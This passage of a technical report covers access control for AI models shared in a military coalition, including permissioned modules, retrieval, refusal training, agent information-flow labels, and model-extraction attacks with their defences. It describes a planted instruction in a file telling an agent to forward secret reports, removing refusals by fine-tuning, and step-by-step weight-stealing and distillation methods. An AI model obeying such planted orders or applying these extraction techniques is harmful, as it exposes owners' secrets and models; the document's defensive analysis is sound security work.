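The researchers tested the design on GPT-2, an older language model, using 50 Reddit forums to represent compartments and 500 random sets of permissions. Compared with the public model, the modules cut perplexity by 38 per cent with access to every forum and by 11.5 per cent with access to one. Ordinary fine-tuning on all the data, which protects nothing, cut it by 48 per cent. Answers took at most 1.9 per cent longer and memory use per processor rose by up to 13 per cent, but this required running three processors in parallel.

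B may want to contribute its own reports without handing them over. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that allows this. Each data owner trains a module alongside a frozen copy of the same public model, which keeps the separately trained modules compatible. The owners then join their modules into one model, and anyone running it can leave a module out. In a test with collections of mathematics, code and educational text, the public model averaged 36.9 and the combined model 47.8. A model trained on all the data together, with about twice the computing, averaged 51.5.

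The combined model's score was measured after a final round of tuning the router on public text chosen to resemble the private collections. This tuning lets each collection affect how the router treats the others, so an owner who wants strict non-interference would need to skip it. Without it, the model scored 46.7, which still achieves two thirds of the possible gain.

Shi and colleagues also tried to extract the mathematical documents. They gave the model the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 documents, made ten attempts at each, and counted a success when the continuation was at least 90 per cent similar to the original. They succeeded with 0.7 per cent of the documents on the combined model, 1.6 per cent on a model trained only on the mathematics, and 0.1 per cent on the public model, which was not trained on them. Subtracting the public model's rate, training exposed about 60 of the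 10,000 documents in the combined model. A user whose permissions exclude the module cannot extract those 60, but somebody who has the module's file can. A should keep its modules on its own servers, and B will have to decide whether to trust A with B's modules.

Modules are easy to update. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) reports that replacing a coding module with a better-trained one raised coding scores by 16.5 points and left scores in other subjects essentially unchanged. Adding a module takes the same amount of compute however many there already are, whereas retraining a single model takes more with each new subject. The method also retrains the router, but A could safely do that only on material that every user may see.

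Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025), in *Permissioned LLMs*, used an even smaller kind of module called a LoRA adapter. It leaves a weight matrix W alone and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + U · V

If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the thin matrices are 64 wide, the adapter has about 3 per cent as many weights as W. For A's language model, that comes to roughly 0.4 gigabytes per compartment.

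Users with access to two compartments were the difficult case. The researchers divided a set of factual questions into ten subjects and measured how far the share of exactly correct answers fell when they switched on the wrong adapters. A large fall is good because it means the adapters contain useful knowledge that only the right users can access.

| How an eight-billion-weight model combined two subjects | Fall in accuracy with the wrong adapters (percentage points) | Extra training |
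|---|---|---|
| Run both adapters and average them | 20 | None |
| Merge the two adapters beforehand | 18 | None |
| Train a new adapter on both subjects | 59 | One adapter for each combination |

The adapters interfere with one another when the owner averages or merges them. Training an adapter for each combination works but brings back the exponential growth that modules were supposed to avoid. Separation also lowers accuracy. On new questions, the single-subject adapters gave exactly the right answer 2 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for one adapter trained on all ten subjects. Jayaraman and colleagues attribute this gap to how little data each single-subject adapter had. On most of their other datasets, the two approaches had similar accuracy.

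To check that the right adapter was on, the researchers used membership inference as an audit. With one adapter active, the attack distinguished that adapter's training records from those of other compartments almost perfectly on most of the datasets. This suggests that the switching works, but it also means that a user with access to a compartment can test which records are in it. The researchers' proof that the separation works assumes that users cannot change their own permissions. A's security would then depend on the program that looks up permissions and switches modules, which is far easier to inspect than 7 billion weights.

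*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that strict partitioning is impractical because it is nearly impossible to separate privileged knowledge from general abilities without degrading the model. This is a fair objection to partitioning a model that has already trained on everything, and the unlearning results support it. The objection is weaker when the owner trains the modules separately from the start, since the shared part never contains a secret. The paper instead proposes steering the model's activations according to the user's permissions, which leaves the secrets in the weights.

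### Keeping the reports outside the model

A can also leave the reports out of training and use retrieval-augmented generation. It keeps the reports in a store, and when an officer asks a question, software finds the most relevant ones and adds their text to the model's input. The existing labels work unchanged because the reports are still documents. A can withdraw a report or change its marking in seconds, and an attacker who steals the weights gets nothing from the store.

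The software should search only the reports the officer may read, and rank them using word counts from those reports alone. If it instead found the ten best matches among all 10,000 reports and then removed the forbidden ones, an officer from C who asked about an airfield and got three reports back could infer that seven others exist. Redacting the finished answer would also be too late, because the model would already have read the secret, which may have influenced the rest of the answer.

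Retrieving ten reports of 700 tokens each adds about a second of computing to each question on A's processor. The larger drawback is that retrieval limits what the model can do with the reports. Tiwari and colleagues expect retrieval to work well for specific questions, and fine-tuning to work better for learning specialist vocabulary or combining knowledge from many documents. They also doubt that retrieval suits image classifiers. Jayaraman and colleagues set out the conditions under which a retrieval system enforces permissions correctly, but they did not test such a system.

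For the joint headquarters, A should probably start with retrieval, using a model fine-tuned only on the 1,000 reports that everyone may read. The model learns the vocabulary from those reports and gets the rest from the store. A can add modules later if its analysts find the answers too shallow.

### Training a model to refuse

An approach that needs fewer resources is to train one model on all 10,000 reports and teach it to refuse officers who lack the clearance. The simplest version starts each question with a tag that names the permitted compartment. When Jayaraman and colleagues fine-tuned models this way, the tag had little effect. The models' audit scores were between 0.50 and 0.59, where guessing would score 0.5.

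In *SudoLM*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) did much better with a password of ten random tokens. They trained models to answer protected questions when the password came first and otherwise refuse. On medical questions this worked almost perfectly. On facts about invented authors, a version of Llama 3 scored 97 out of 100 on a combined measure of correct answers and refusals. But the test had about ten times as many questions to answer as to refuse, so failures to refuse had little effect on the score. The published accuracy, precision and recall imply that the model answered about 43 of 400 protected questions without the password. Across the three models tested, this failure rate ranged from 1 to 17 per cent.

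The researchers also tried 30 wrong passwords, and none of them worked. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, there are some 10⁵¹ possible passwords, so an officer is more likely to rephrase the question, ask for a translation, or borrow the password from a colleague than to guess it. The password is also fixed and distinguishes only two levels of access.

Later work reports higher rejection rates, with *Chain-of-Authorization* (2026) rejecting nearly 100 per cent of unauthorised requests. Even at 99.9 per cent, one in every 1,000 would get through, and somebody looking for a gap will do more damage than a random sample suggests.

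Refusal offers hardly any protection if B has the weights. The weights still contain the reports' contents, so B could expose them by fine-tuning the model to answer everything, as attackers have done with similar safeguards. If A left those reports out of training, no change B makes to the model will reveal them.

Refusals still help the user, because a model with the relevant module switched off may otherwise invent an answer, which is dangerous at a headquarters. But the wording of a refusal can leak information. If the model replies "You are not cleared for this", C learns that A has reports on the subject. To avoid this, the model should give the same reply it would give if A had no such reports.

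### Permitted answers that add up

All these methods check one report or one answer at a time. Suppose three reports marked for all three countries place bombers at the same airfield on three different nights. Public tables show no moon on any of those nights, and a shared flight schedule shows that no radar aircraft was nearby. An officer from C who puts these facts together can guess that A has an infrared sensor. Non-interference does not prevent this, because the officer was permitted to see all of the information used.

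People have always been able to make such connections, but a language model can make them much faster. It can compare all of C's 1,000 reports, which come to 700,000 tokens, in minutes. An experiment by Tiwari and colleagues gives some indication of how much neighbouring compartments can reveal. They closed the forum that a piece of text came from and left many others open. The best improvement in perplexity was about 40 per cent, only slightly smaller than with the forum open. This helps if the aim is a useful model for C, but it also means that users can still learn something about the subject of a closed compartment.

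A can put a higher marking on the combination of the three reports, as US rules already allow for compilations. The software can then withhold the third report once C's staff have seen the other two. It must track which reports C's staff have seen as a group, because C's officers talk to each other. But they can still learn something from a report suddenly becoming unavailable.

A should look for these combinations before anyone from C logs in. It can give C's 1,000 reports and public information to a strong model, then ask the model to work out each secret listed in the decision record. If the model guesses the infrared sensor, A can remove the hour from the sightings and repeat the test. The test covers only secrets listed in the record.

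### Filters at the network boundary

Coalition networks usually have a guard between them, a checkpoint that inspects everything that crosses. It can read a file's label, verify its signature, check its format and search for forbidden words. Some sites also use a data diode, hardware that carries data in only one direction. Owl Cyber Defense, which sells such devices, recommends in *Overcoming the Challenges of Coalition Data Sharing* placing them at several points in a network, so that an intruder who breaks into one part cannot move on to the next. The company also warns that the United States restricts the export of its approved products, so partners outside the Five Eyes need different ones.

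A guard works very well for A's classifier because it can block everything except the 60 type names and "unknown aircraft". Each answer then carries at most log₂ 61, or about 5.9 bits, even if the software behind the guard has a serious fault.

Free text is much harder to filter. A word list that blocks "infrared" will let through "we saw them in complete darkness". A second language model used as a filter would catch more but could still miss a paraphrase. The guard can rely on labels instead, but then a person or program has to label each answer correctly.

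### Agents that read mixed sources

Information-flow control can label the output of an agent, which is a model that carries out tasks with tools, such as searching a data store and sending email. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes labels with two parts, one for whether the data is trustworthy and one for who may read it. When the agent combines sources, the result may go only to readers allowed to see all of them. A already calculates release markings this way.

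Applied simply, this soon makes an agent useless. Once it has read one report marked for A only, everything it writes afterwards is for A only, so it cannot send C even a weather forecast. Microsoft's FIDES and Google DeepMind's CaMeL, both from 2025, avoid much of the problem by keeping documents away from the model that plans the work. The planner handles them as variables whose contents it cannot see, and a separate model without tools reads the contents when necessary.

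Suppose an officer from A asks the agent to send C tomorrow's landing times:

1. The planner decides to find the timetable, extract the times and email them to C.
2. The search returns the timetable, marked for all three countries, and an intelligence report for A only. Each goes into its own variable with its label.
3. The second model extracts the times from the timetable. The result keeps the timetable's label.
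4. Before sending, the email tool compares the label with the recipient. C is on it, so the message goes out.

The check also helps against planted instructions. If a file from C's network contains a hidden order to forward A's latest reports, the agent might obey it, but the email tool would find the label {A} and block the message.

Both teams used AgentDojo, a public test in which agents do office tasks while attackers hide instructions in the material the agents read. CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks with its guarantees in force, compared with 84 per cent for an unprotected agent. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), the FIDES paper, reports a modest loss of usefulness.

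FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which covers data that the agent copies or transforms, but not information revealed by the agent's choices. If the agent sends C "proceed" when a secret report is empty and "wait" when it is not, C learns something about the report even though neither word came from it. Full non-interference would forbid this, but would also rule out many useful tasks.

Sometimes A will want to tell C something from a report marked for A only, such as a warning that bombers have moved. The agent can draft the message, but it can't clear it for release by calculating labels. One of A's disclosure officers has to change the marking. If the drafts pile up, officers will start approving them without reading them. A should give the agent a fixed form for warnings, with the aircraft type, the place and the date but no hour, which an officer can check in a few seconds.

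## Copying a model through its answers

C never receives the classifier's weights, and it loses its access when the operation ends. But C can save every picture together with A's answer and use these labeled pictures to train its own classifier. This kind of model extraction could let C escape most of the conditions that A has set.

### What a copier wants

The most ambitious copier wants the weights, because they would reveal everything the model file reveals. An enemy planning disguises needs only fidelity, which means that the copy gives the same answers as the original, including the same mistakes. A paint scheme that fools the copy helps the enemy only if it also fools the original. A partner that only wants to keep recognising aircraft after the operation needs accuracy, which means that its copy is right about as often as A's model, even if it makes different mistakes.

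Suppose the original and a copy each misidentify 10 pictures out of 100. They are equally accurate, but if they get different pictures wrong, they disagree about 20 and the copy's fidelity is only 80 per cent.

### Solving for the last layer

*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed that when a model returns probabilities, a copier can sometimes find its weights by solving equations. This suits C best when A downloads a public image network, leaves it unchanged, and trains only a new last layer on its own pictures. If C knows which public network A used, it can run that network itself to compute the 2,048 numbers, called features, that reach the last layer.

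An owner could easily end up in this position. *Gecko* (2026) describes a system for private inference that keeps only one layer of a large image network secret and leaves the rest public. Its classifier was right 95.5 per cent of the time, compared with 94.5 per cent for a model trained in the standard way from the same public network, so an owner may see no loss of quality that would discourage it from using such a design.

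Let x be the list of features for one picture. The last layer gives type i the score wᵢ · x + bᵢ, and the model turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the total. The total is the same for every type, so it cancels when C divides one probability by another:

ln(pᵢ / pₖ) = (wᵢ − wₖ) · x + (bᵢ − bₖ)

C knows the left side from the answer and x from the public network. The equation is linear in the unknowns, which are the 2,048 differences in weights and the one difference in constants.

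With a single feature, two queries are enough. If a picture with x = 1 gets probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269, the logarithm of their ratio is 1. If a picture with x = 3 gets 0.9933 and 0.0067, the logarithm is 5. The difference in weights must then be 2 and the difference in constants −1.

With 2,048 features, C needs 2,049 pictures whose features are not combinations of one another. Every answer contains the probabilities of all 61 names (the 60 types and "unknown aircraft"), so C can use the same 2,049 queries to solve for every type's weights. If A allows 500 queries a day, C finishes on the fifth day. C can't tell whether A added the same amounts to every type's weights, but this would raise all the scores equally, so the answers would stay the same.

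Tramèr and colleagues tested the method on models with two possible answers and needed 41 queries on average. The copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. They also copied an Amazon-hosted model that recognised handwritten digits, using 650 queries in 70 seconds at a cost of about seven cents.

A can spoil the equations by training all the layers, as it should for the release version anyway. The features C computes from the public network will then be slightly wrong, and C would have to solve for the whole network. Tramèr and colleagues did this for a network of 2,225 weights, using 11,125 queries, or five per weight, to reach 99.96 per cent agreement. At that rate, A's 25.6 million weights would take 128 million queries, or about 700 years at 500 a day, and nobody has shown that the method works on a network of that size. Decision-tree models are more exposed, and *From Counterfactuals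 to Trees* gives algorithms that reconstruct them with provably perfect fidelity.

### Rounded probabilities and bare names

Rounding the probabilities gives only limited protection against copying. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five decimal places had no effect on the attack. Rounding to two or three weakened it, but it still did far better than an attack that used only the class names.

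Those models had between three and ten possible answers, and rounding would probably hinder copying more with A's model, which has 61. If the model gives the name "airliner" a probability of 0.995 for a clear picture of one, the other 60 names share 0.005, or about 0.00008 each. Rounded to two decimal places, these all become zero, and C can't take the logarithm of zero. C would respond by sending blurred or blended pictures, for which the model spreads its probability more evenly.

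If A returns only the most likely name, C no longer gets equations. Each answer tells it only that one score was higher than the other 60. Tramèr and colleagues could still copy single-layer models to over 99.9 per cent agreement, using 100 queries for every weight. Applied to A's last layer, this recipe takes C from days to decades:

| What C gets for each picture | Queries to copy the last layer | Time at 500 a day |
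|---|---|---|
| 61 probabilities at full precision | 2,049 | 5 days |
| The most likely name | About 12.5 million | 68 years |

The second figure is a number of queries that worked on small models, so a more efficient attack might need fewer. It is still a strong reason to return only names.

### The last layer of a language model

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used only queries to recover the weights of the entire last layer of two small commercial OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20.

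The attack exploits the shape of that layer. A language model computes a fairly short list of h internal numbers, then multiplies it by a large table of weights to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. Suppose h is 2, the vocabulary has three tokens, and the model multiplies its first internal number by (1, 0, 2) and its second by (0, 1, 1), then adds the results. For any query, the third score will be twice the first plus the second, so only two of the three scores are independent.

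The same happens on a larger scale. If an attacker collects many full lists of scores, the first h lists are independent of one another, where h is the model's hidden size. Every later list is a combination of those already collected. The attacker can therefore find h by counting the independent lists, a number known as the rank. For Pythia-1.4B, a public model with a hidden size of 2,048, the attack came within one of the correct figure. The attacker can also recover the table of weights from the lists, apart from an unknown mixing of its columns that can't be determined from the outputs.

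OpenAI's service returned log-probabilities for only the top five tokens, but it let users add a bonus to the scores of tokens they chose. The researchers used the bonus to push four tokens at a time into the top five, compared each with the token that would otherwise have come first, and subtracted the bonus. Repeating this across the vocabulary gave them the full list of scores. OpenAI confirmed that the hidden sizes they found were right. For a version of GPT-3.5, finding the hidden size cost $200, and the researchers estimated that extracting the full layer, which they did not do, would cost about $2,000.

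OpenAI and Google both changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues had suggested several defences, such as preventing users from combining the bonus with log-probabilities, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. They saw no obvious way to reach the layers below. However, *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) shows that if the layer underneath passes its data through a narrow bottleneck, the outputs can reveal the bottleneck's width, though not the layer's weights.

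A's aircraft classifier doesn't have this weakness. It has 2,048 features but only 61 outputs, so the rank can't exceed 61 and doesn't reveal the hidden size. A's language model could be attacked this way. If its hidden size is 4,096, which is usual for a model with 7 billion weights, the simplest version of the attack would need about 4.2 million queries to find that size, or 23 years at 500 a day. The attack won't work if A offers only text, without bonuses or log-probabilities.

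### How much the answers can carry

Each answer from the full classifier picks one of 70 types, so it carries at most log₂ 70, or 6.13, bits of information. So 10,000 answers carry at most 61,300 bits, which is under 8 kilobytes, while the weights fill 102 megabytes. The release version has only 61 possible answers, so each answer can carry slightly less.

To receive 102 megabytes at 6.13 bits an answer, C would need at least 134 million answers, which would take about 730 years at 500 a day. The weights contain some redundancy, but even if 4 bits per weight were enough, C would need about 90 years. This limit applies to any method of attack. *Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin) proves a general form of it for attacks on language models, in which the number of queries needed is inversely proportional to the number of bits each answer leaks about the secret. A list of 61 probabilities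 at 32 bits each can carry 1,952 bits, about 330 times as much as a name.

The limit doesn't prevent imitation, because C doesn't have to learn everything from A's answers. It can start from a public network already trained on a large collection of photographs, which responds to edges, wings and engine shapes. C then only has to learn which combinations of these features go with which name, and a few kilobytes can be enough for that.

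The French contest gives an idea of how many answers C would need. Its model, which drew on a collection of 10,200 photographs, classified 84 per cent of new ones correctly. C can collect 10,000 answers in 20 days. C's copy would probably do somewhat worse than the French model, because A's answers include mistakes and some aircraft appear far more often than others in an operation. But C could have a usable classifier within a month without holding A's weights.

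### Training an imitation

Distillation needs no special skill. C would fine-tune a public network on its saved pictures and A's answers. It could then look for pictures its copy is unsure about and send those to A. Tramèr and colleagues found that choosing queries this way worked much better than choosing them at random for simple models, but little better for small neural networks.

C has real pictures of aircraft, but a copier may not need realistic inputs. In *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) used random sequences of words as queries to copy language models that answered questions and judged whether one sentence followed from another. This worked provided both the owner and the copier had started from a large pretrained model.

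*OML* (2024) proves that a copier with unlimited queries can eventually imitate any model that answers authorised users correctly. If the number of possible inputs is finite, the copier can query each one and store the answers in a table. Otherwise, the copier trains its own model on more and more examples, and that model's error shrinks towards zero. The proof's upper bound on this error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of queries, so halving the bound takes four times as many queries.

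### The distillation of Claude

The largest known cases involve commercial language models. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese AI companies of copying abilities from its Claude models through a combined 16 million-plus exchanges, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, and grading answers for use in training |
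| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding and computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

Each account averaged only about 700 exchanges, which C could make in two days under its quota. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

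Other accounts describe the same practice. In a February letter to a US congressional committee, OpenAI said Chinese companies were using third-party routers to get round its restrictions, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. The letter also described a move towards multi-stage pipelines that clean the collected data and combine it with other training methods. In September, the NSA, the FBI and the US cyber security agency CISA issued a joint warning. The warning named six companies that had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, according to MeriTalk.

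The accusers have commercial and political reasons to make the threat look large, and Computer Weekly points out that the American companies are themselves accused of taking other people's data. Outsiders also can't easily tell how good the copies are. In April, White House official Michael Kratsios said the campaigns let foreign companies release models that "appear" to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A model can match another on public tests and still be worse at other tasks. For A, the scale of the campaigns matters more than the quality of the copies, because Claude's copiers had to collect examples of an enormous range of tasks, while C needs examples of only 60.

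### What a copy undoes

A sets a quota on how many pictures its servers will classify for C, but C can run a copy on as many pictures as its own computers can handle. The copy will also keep working after A closes C's accounts. C can put it on drones that have no radio link, or give it to another country. Under the decision record, C may not pass on what it receives, but C might argue that it owns a model it trained itself.

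The copy also shares weaknesses with B's drones, so C can use it to find disguises that work on both, even if the copy isn't very good. Tramèr and colleagues cite work by Papernot and others, who aimed for copies that agreed with the original on only about 80 per cent of inputs. Pictures altered to fool those copies still had a high probability of fooling the original.

C's copy receives no updates and learns only what the answers show. Even if some knowledge of the ten sensitive types had survived in A's weights, the copy could not acquire it if it never affected an answer. Similarly, the model that Lee and colleagues distilled did not pick up the original's hidden knowledge of Korean.

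### How far a copy exposes the training data

Tramèr and colleagues used a copied model to reconstruct the faces of the 40 people the original could recognise. Making the copy took 41,216 queries. They then searched on the copy for the image that maximised the probability of each person's name, and got recognisable faces for all 40. Running the same search by querying the original would have taken around 800,000 queries.

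This poses less of a risk to A. The faces were recognisable because each category contained one person. Each category in A's classifier contains more than a thousand different photographs of one aircraft type, so the same search would at best produce something like a typical example of that type, not the photograph from inside the hangar. Tramèr and colleagues did recover individual training images from another kind of model, but that kind stores some of its training examples and compares new inputs with them, which A's classifier doesn't do.

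Membership inference should also work poorly on an imitation trained only on names, because its training data doesn't include the original's confidence in each picture. C would do much better if it solved for the last layer exactly, because it could then compute A's full probabilities for any picture without sending a query, and run as many membership tests as it liked.

### Quotas and pooled answers

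At 500 queries a day, C collects 90,000 answers over a 180-day operation. That would give C more labelled pictures than the roughly 82,000 A used to train the release version. Cutting the quota to 100 a day would still leave C with 18,000, more than the collection behind the French contest. A much lower quota would stop C from doing the job it was given the model for.

A could count aircraft instead of pictures. If C's camera follows one aircraft for 200 frames, A would return one name for all of them. C could then label every frame with that name, but a copy would learn less from 200 views of one aircraft on one afternoon than from 200 different aircraft. An honest C would lose almost nothing under this rule, so it is better than a lower cap.

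Two partners can get around separate quotas by pooling the model's answers. If another country, D, joins on the same terms, C and D can together collect 1,000 answers a day. They would need ten days instead of 20 to reach 10,000 answers, and three days instead of five to solve for an exposed last layer. They can exchange the saved answers on a disk, and A cannot see the exchange.

B is a bigger risk because its sealed copy runs without A's supervision. At 30 frames a second, the copy can label 10,000 frames in under six minutes. A can limit how many frames each key will process, as it might for its leases, but B's drones need a generous limit. A should therefore decide how many answers it can tolerate across all its partners and divide that total among them, while assuming that B could exceed it.

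### Spotting a copier

Anthropic detected copying from patterns across many accounts, such as huge volumes of nearly identical prompts aimed at one ability, although a single prompt looked harmless. By October 2026 the company had built stronger defences, and Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports a drop in harvested data of around 90 to 99 per cent.

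Much of that success came from protecting Claude's written reasoning, which is more useful for training than its final answers. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic controls how this reasoning can move between accounts and uses a two-stage classifier to block attempts to extract it. It also bans persistent offenders or caps their use, and charges them for blocked queries. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that the system wrongly flags fewer than one in 1,000 legitimate requests.

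A has fewer options because its classifier produces no reasoning that A could withhold. It gives only a name, which C needs for its operation and which could also be used to train a copy. A can still detect crude attacks. The software that counts C's queries could raise an alarm when C sends the same picture with small changes, blends of two aircraft, magazine photographs, or aircraft types that don't fly in the region. If the software wrongly blocked 0.1 per cent of C's pictures, C would lose one picture every two days.

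A patient copier can avoid these signs. In *Covert Learning*, Canetti and Karchmer (2021) found that, for some simple kinds of model, including decision trees, somebody can learn from a model while hiding what they are trying to learn from anyone who watches the queries. The learner disguises informative queries so that no efficient program can tell them from random ones, and keeps a secret that lets it use the answers. The proof assumes, as cryptographers widely believe, that a large set of simple equations is very hard to solve when some of them contain random errors.

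Karchmer's *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023) applied this to defences. It proved, under a stronger version of the same assumption, that if a model is equivalent to a decision tree of reasonable size, no efficient monitor can both let honest users work freely and guarantee to stop copying. The theorem doesn't cover image networks, and it rules out only a guarantee, so a monitor may still catch many copiers in practice. But it means A can't expect better statistics to solve the problem in general.

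C doesn't need cryptography anyway. An honest C sends pictures of the aircraft it meets, taken by its own cameras in the weather and at the distances that matter to it. Those are the best pictures it could choose for training a copy. C can therefore use the model honestly for six months, then decide to train a copy on the saved pictures and answers. No monitor could have detected the copying from the queries, because C sent them for ordinary use before it decided to copy the model.

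### Giving slightly wrong answers

If A deliberately adds random errors to its answers, they become only slightly less useful for training. Suppose A gives a wrong name 10 per cent of the time, deciding afresh for each query. C can send the same picture five times and take the majority answer, which is wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) proves that, for the kinds of model it studies, such randomness raises the number of queries needed by only a logarithmic factor. If A always gives the same error for the same picture, C can crop the picture slightly and try again.

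Other methods aim the errors at the copy. *QUEEN* (2024) describes a defence that alters its answers to queries it judges sensitive. If ŷ is the true probability and ŷ′ is what a copy would currently predict, the owner returns

ỹ = 2ŷ′ − ŷ

If the true probability is 0.9 and the copy would predict 0.6, the owner returns 0.3. Training on 0.3 moves the copy's prediction down by as much as training on 0.9 would have moved it up. The owner has to guess what the copy would predict, and the method needs probabilities, which A doesn't return. An honest user would also see a near-certain identification reported as doubtful.

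This loss of usefulness is hard to avoid. *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* (2022) analyses a defence for models with two possible answers. If the defended model keeps a share 1 − ε of its usefulness, a copy made with standard training will have an error of at least ε. To force an error of 20 per cent on the copy, the owner has to give up 20 per cent of the usefulness. *Model Privacy* (2025) offers a broader framework for weighing usefulness against protection, and notes that many proposed defences lack both a theoretical basis and a standard way to test them. A few wrong answers may be acceptable in a film recommendation service, but C is identifying aircraft in a military operation, where one deliberate error could lead somebody to fire on an airliner, so A should not alter the model's answers at all.

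### Watermarks and fingerprints

If A can't prevent a copy, it may still want to recognise one. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) distinguishes defences that restrict what each answer reveals from those that check whether a suspect model is a copy.

A watermark is a pattern that the owner puts into the answers so that a copy will learn it. A could use a secret key to pick one picture in 200 and return a particular wrong name for it. If A later found a suspicious model, it could test the model on 20 of those pictures. An unrelated model that chose among the 60 wrong names at random would match five or more of A's about once in 60,000 trials. But over 90,000 queries A would have misidentified 450 aircraft, which is unacceptable for the same reason as before.

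A fingerprint uses mistakes that the model already makes, so it doesn't change any of the answers C receives. Before giving C access, A can collect a few hundred pictures that the release version gets wrong in unusual ways, and keep them secret. A high-fidelity copy will repeat many of these errors. Different models often confuse the same pairs of similar fighters, so A should first test the pictures on several classifiers that it trained independently and discard any that those classifiers get wrong in the same way as the release version.

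A careful copier can weaken both. C could correct some of A's answers by hand, or continue training on pictures it has labelled itself. Krishna and colleagues found that watermarking worked against naive copiers but failed against more sophisticated ones. If A gave C and D different watermarks to find out which of them had leaked, the two could send the same pictures, compare the answers and throw out any that differed.

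A also has to get access to the suspect model. A company can query a rival's product over the internet, but C would keep its copy on a military network. A might be able to test it if C sells the copy, offers it to an ally or loses it in a crashed drone. Even then, a match would prove only that C had trained on A's answers, so the agreement should expressly forbid such training and give A the right to test any aircraft classifier that C offers to others.
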